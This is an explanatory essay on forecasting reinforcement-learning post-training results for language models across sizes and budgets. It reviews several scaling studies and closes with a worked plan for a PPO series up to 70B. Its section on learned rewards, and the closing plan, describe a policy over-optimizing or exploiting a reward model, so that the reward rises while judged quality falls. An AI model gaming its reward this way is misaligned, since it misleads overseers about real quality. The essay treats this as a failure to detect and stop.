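Predicting how a model will do in a longer run is much easier than predicting how a larger model will do, because the data come from the same model and already reflect its starting ability, its software and its response to the reward. Predicting a larger model's results requires assuming that all of these change smoothly with size. A run can follow its own early trend perfectly even if that trend could not have been predicted from smaller models. Accurate forecasts of longer runs, which people often cite as evidence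 that reinforcement learning is predictable at scale, therefore don't show that it is predictable across model sizes.

### From 32B to 72B

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the results of larger models from smaller ones. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with a verifiable reward. They kept the learning rate, batch size, KL coefficient and clip range the same at every size, and ran each configuration three times.

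Their test loss $L$ is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. They describe it with

$$\log L(N,X) = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $X$ is the amount of training, measured as either computation or data. On a logarithmic plot, each model's loss follows a straight line with slope $-k$ and a height set by $E$. The slope gets steeper as models grow, but $k$ can't exceed $K_{\max}$, and it reaches half that value at size $N_0$.

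For the base models, the fit to runs up to 32B gave $K_{\max} = 0.163$ and $N_0 = 17$ billion when $X$ was the amount of data. These constants imply the following:

| Policy | $k$ | Errors removed by doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.005 | 0.3% |
| 7B | 0.048 | 3.2% |
| 32B | 0.106 | 7.1% |
| 72B, predicted | 0.132 | 8.7% |

The 0.5B model provides very little information about the slope. Its loss was about 0.94, so doubling the data would lower it by 0.003, while the standard deviation of its measured loss was about 0.008. Even ten times the data would lower the loss by only 0.01.

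Tan and colleagues report that the prediction for the 72B model matched its results closely, but the smaller models predicted only the slope of its line. The law has no formula for the line's height, $E(N)$, so a team can't predict it from runs up to 32B, and the paper doesn't explain how it was set for 72B. The height matters because raising $E$ by 0.1 turns a predicted loss of 0.40 into 0.44, and doubling the data would not quite offset the increase. A team also can't get $E$ from the large model's accuracy before training, because the law breaks down when $X$ is zero, so it would need the first few checkpoints of the large run.

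The slope predicted from smaller models was fairly accurate. For the base models, the predicted slope at 72B was 0.132, while a separate fit to the early steps of the runs gives 0.116. For the instruction-tuned models, both methods give 0.107.

An appendix to the same paper gives a more flexible formula with two parameters specific to each model: $\lambda$, the largest reduction in loss that training can achieve, and the amount of data needed to achieve half that reduction. Tan and colleagues took the shared parameters from the smaller models but fitted these two to the 72B run itself. Extrapolating $\lambda$ from the smaller models would have misled them, because in fits to the first 30% of training it rose from 0.07 at 3B to 0.33 at 32B, then fell to 0.31 at 72B.

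This is one sign of the saturation that the paper reports beyond 32B, where $k$ still grows but more slowly. At equal compute, the 32B model was initially ahead of the 72B model because each of its steps used less compute, so it could take more of them. But only one Qwen model was larger than 32B, and the formula has a built-in maximum, so the fitted $K_{\max}$ is weak evidence about what would happen at 200B.

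The same formula fitted Llama 3 models of 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B, with different constants. The implied slope at 70B is 0.074, about 30% lower than for the instruction-tuned 72B Qwen model. The shape of the curve may carry over to a new model family, but a team has to refit the constants. The high $R^2$ (above 0.99 in both families) is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears, because each size's curve has its own height and most of the variation in loss is between sizes.

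The forecasts covered only mathematics problems like those used in training. Scores on programming and science questions hardly changed, and some of the larger models, particularly at 14B, got worse at a set of logic puzzles as training continued.

### From 50,000 GPU-hours to 100,000

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made longer-run forecasts on a much bigger budget. They developed a training recipe called ScaleRL, which uses a relative of GRPO and verifiable mathematical rewards, and fitted its results with a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve):

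$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ controls how sharply the curve rises around that point. With $B = 2$, for example, a run has made 80% of its total gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

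In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours, closely matched the second half. This is good evidence that the recipe stays stable for a very long time, but weaker evidence that the curve can predict large improvements, because little improvement remained. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. Even if the total gain were 40 points, the second half would have added only about 2, which is also the margin of error they estimated for the ceiling from three repeated runs.

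The choice of curve mattered more than the amount of data. A power law fitted to the same 8B run predicted a ceiling of 100% when the fit started at 1,500 hours and 74% when it started at 5,000. The sigmoid gave 64.5% from both starting points, close to where the run levelled off.

They also trained Llama-4 Scout, a much larger MoE model, and fitted a new curve to its first 16,000 GPU-hours. The curve had a ceiling of 71% and correctly predicted Scout's results up to 45,000 hours. The 8B curves, whose ceilings were 58.5% to 64.5%, did not predict Scout's ceiling. The Scout result is therefore another forecast of a longer run from its early part, although it shows that the same kind of curve fits both models.

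*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao et al., 2025) forecasts a model's weights instead of its score. It reports that a single dominant direction of change in each weight matrix recovered about 99% of the reasoning performance and moved almost in a straight line during training. Extrapolating it from the early steps made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept over 96% of the performance. The models ranged from 7B to 32B, but each forecast used the model's own early steps. A 7B model's weight changes can't simply be extended to a 70B model, because the matrices have different shapes.

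### When the early leader ends up behind

Khatri and colleagues found that a method can be ahead at a small budget and behind at a large one, because a method that improves quickly at first may level off lower. The table illustrates this with their fitted curves for two limits on response length, applied to an invented starting pass rate of 30%.

| GPU-hours | Limit of about 14,000 tokens | Limit of about 32,000 tokens |
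|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54.4% | 36.1% |
| 10,000 | 58.9% | 45.3% |
| 40,000 | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 64.0% |

At 10,000 hours, the run with the shorter limit was well ahead, so a team that stopped both runs there would choose it and lose 3 points in the long run. Larger batches also started out behind and finished ahead. Tan and colleagues found that the best number of responses per prompt also depended on the budget, with small groups better at first and large ones better later.

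Khatri and colleagues also raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% by computing the model's output layer in 32-bit numbers (FP32) in both the generating and the training software. This layer produces the token probabilities, so the extra precision reduces training-inference mismatch. With all the other ScaleRL changes in place, however, returning this layer to lower precision made little difference to the 8B model, while the larger Scout model did worse. A team that tested the final recipe only at 8B might have dropped a fix that its larger model needed.

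Some failures did not appear in the curves. Several runs with GSPO, which uses one importance ratio per response, diverged partway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this at 8B, but repeated restarts did not fix it on Scout.

### Forecasts outside the training task

Most of these forecasts were for problems similar to the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also looked at other tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO and verifiable rewards, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which took the total compute to nearly twice that of the fitted portion.

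Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average across tests, but much less reliable for programming and planning, where scores moved erratically. The average hides these errors, so a team that cares about programming should forecast that score separately.

Cheng and colleagues compared the sigmoid with a simpler curve that rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable, so the team could not have told from a good early fit which one to trust. After 200 steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. They also derive both curves from a simplified model of how reinforcement learning shifts a policy between reasoning strategies, but the derivation holds only over a limited range of training,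 so it supports short extrapolations better than long ones.

### Does entropy predict the ceiling?

Another proposal is to predict performance from the policy's entropy. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted runs with verifiable rewards to

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $R$ is the score on held-out problems and $H$ is the entropy. As the policy becomes more certain, $H$ falls and the score rises. At zero entropy the policy has no uncertainty left to trade for a higher score, so the ceiling is $b - a$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, a policy at an entropy of 1 nat scores 33%, and its ceiling is 50%.

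Cui and colleagues report that $a$ and $b$ change smoothly with the logarithm of model size within a model family. In principle, a team could therefore estimate both from small runs and calculate a large model's ceiling before training it, which ScaleRL's fits do not do.

The law depends on the rest of the recipe staying the same. Khatri and colleagues found that two runs with different batch sizes had nearly identical entropy at each step, but the run with the larger batch did much better on a separate mathematics test, which entropy alone can't explain. Changing the batch size between the small and large runs could therefore make the predicted ceiling wrong, and so could a bonus or clipping rule that keeps entropy high.

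### Hyperparameter laws and a reversal in games

The most complete test of forecasts across budgets comes from computer games. In the Google DeepMind study *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play Starpilot and Craftax. They used A2C, which has a policy and a critic, like PPO, but no clipping. The reward was the game's own score.

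They first searched for the best batch size and learning rate at several small compute budgets, then fitted each as a power law in total compute. The best batch size grew about 2.5 times in Starpilot and 1.8 times in Craftax with each tenfold increase in compute, while the best learning rate hardly changed. (For Craftax, the paper reports a slight increase in its text but a slight decrease in its table.) At ten times the largest budget used for fitting, the predicted settings scored 32.0 in Starpilot and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings.

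To forecast performance, they checked which agent in each pair scored higher on the same game levels and converted the results to Elo ratings. The ratings followed a much smoother trend than the average game score did.

| Game | Forecast at 10 times the compute | Forecast at 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 41 points too high | 80 points too high |
| Craftax | 45 points too low | 81 points too high |

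An 80-point error shifts the expected win rate by about 11 percentage points, which is small for such a long extrapolation. However, both long forecasts were too optimistic.

The trend also reversed over part of the range in Craftax. A larger network beat a smaller one at $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations, lost to it at $3\times10^{14}$, and beat it again at $10^{15}$. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues think this happened because the agents first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon and largely stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another needs little extra capacity, and the smaller network could play more games on the same budget.

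A team with only two small runs could hit a reversal like this and fit a trend in the wrong direction. The DeepMind researchers had seven budgets, noticed the problem and left the lowest budget out of their Craftax hyperparameter fits. That was reasonable, but they decided it after seeing the results, and a team that chooses which runs to count afterwards can make almost any forecast look good.

### Why more small runs don't settle the question

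König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat this as a problem of external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the conditions of the experiment. Training more small models reduces the noise in a trend, but only larger runs can establish that the trend continues. König and colleagues point out that people who announce a "scaling law" are usually claiming that it does.

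One group used scaling laws to accurately predict the performance of a 67B pretrained model from models that used a thousandth of the compute. But several groups found that such laws stopped working when the mix of pretraining data changed. An ability that appears only above a certain size can't be studied in smaller models.

A team can also pick the wrong option from small runs. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset. The first version was better at one ordinary learning rate, but the second was better at a slightly higher one. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when every dataset gets the same settings, because those settings may suit one dataset better than another.

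Their remedy was to train the small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the small models' results and those of carefully tuned 1B models to above 0.95. The remedy probably wouldn't work for PPO, because a policy trained at such a low rate would barely differ from the SFT model. A PPO team would have to tune each option separately before comparing them.

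### Why a learned reward is harder to forecast

Nearly all the language-model forecasts above used verifiable rewards, which is the best reason to doubt that they apply to ordinary RLHF. When the reward is for a correct answer, the training score and the test score measure the same thing. More training may stop helping, but there is little reward for raising one score without the other. Training on a learned reward model can lead to over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Neither the straight line nor the sigmoid allows for that fall.

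The early part of an over-optimized run can look just like a run approaching its ceiling. In the earlier example of Gao and colleagues' formula with $b = 0.5$, the gain in gold reward slows as it nears its peak at about 7 nats. A team that fitted a sigmoid to the first 4 nats would expect the gain to level off and stay there, but it falls about 40% from its peak by 30 nats.

The effect of model size may also depend on the type of reward. Tan and colleagues found that larger models learned faster from a verifiable reward, whereas Hou and colleagues found that larger policies gained less when trained with a fixed learned reward model. A team using a learned reward therefore has to forecast the reward model's score and the judged quality separately, and pay most attention to the difference between them.

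### A series at 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 70B

Suppose a team plans PPO runs at 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 70B parameters. If compute is proportional to parameters and every run uses the same number of tokens, the first three runs together use about 13% as much compute as the 70B run. The team fits a curve to the 0.5B and 1.5B results, tests it on the 7B run, and uses it to predict the 70B run.

The team should hold the prompts, judge and training method fixed. Ideally, it should also use the 70B run's reward model at every size, so that only the policy changes. Small policies may write text that this reward model scores inaccurately, so the team should check its accuracy at each size. The two small runs should continue well past the point where judged quality peaks, which takes little compute at that size and shows what over-optimization looks like.

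Before starting the 7B run, the team writes down the curve, the range of data it will fit and the result that would count as a failure. Suppose the judge prefers the PPO model to the SFT model 55% of the time at 0.5B and 58% at 1.5B, with 2,000 untied comparisons each. A straight line in log-odds against the logarithm of size gives these forecasts:

| Runs used for the fit | Forecast for 7B | Forecast for 70B |
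|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 1.5B | 62% (56% to 68%) | 68% (56% to 78%) |
| The same, plus a 7B result of 62% | – | 68% (64% to 72%) |
| The same, plus a 7B result of 57% | – | 59% (55% to 63%) |

The ranges are 95% intervals that include only the judge's sampling noise. They would be wider if they also included differences between seeds and uncertainty about whether the trend is a straight line. The first fit can't be used to check whether a line is the right shape, because it has only two points and a line always fits two points exactly.

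A 7B result of 57% would fall inside the forecast range but sharply reduce the predicted gain at 70B, so the 7B test is too weak to confirm the trend by itself. Running three seeds at each of the two small sizes would help, and together those runs would use less compute than the 7B run. A 3B run would help more if the 0.5B results turn out to be mostly noise, as they nearly were for Tan and colleagues.

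Other quantities besides the gain are worth forecasting. The thresholds below are examples, and a team should set its own from the variation between its small runs.

| Quantity | Forecast before the 7B run | Result that stops the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's preference for PPO over SFT | 62%, from the fitted line | Below 56% |
| KL divergence at the judged peak | Close to the value at 1.5B | Less than half that value |
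| Reward model's score and judged quality | Both rise until the peak | The score is on forecast but quality is falling well before it |
| Importance ratios on the first pass, using the engine's probabilities | As close to 1 as in the small runs | A clearly larger spread |
| Responses cut off by the token limit | Below 5% | Above 10% and rising |

The last threshold comes from Khatri and colleagues, whose runs usually became unstable when the length limit cut off 10% to 15% of responses. Their larger model had fewer responses cut off than their 8B model, so an increase at 7B would be a bad sign.

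Stopping the programme means not starting the 70B run until the team can explain the miss. The team shouldn't just fit a new curve through all three points, because no run would be left to test it. If the team does refit, it needs another run, perhaps at 14B, before it can trust the new forecast. A result well above the range also needs an explanation, since the judge may be rewarding length.

If the 7B run passes, the team refits the line to all three results and writes down the forecast for 70B. The smaller models can't predict the 70B run's starting level, so the team can set it from that run's first few checkpoints and then forecast the next few. Suppose the team plans to pause after a tenth of the steps. If the reward model's score and the judged quality are both close to forecast, training continues to the next pause. If the score is on target but the judged quality is below its forecast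 range, the team should stop, because the policy has probably begun to exploit the reward model and more training would make it worse.
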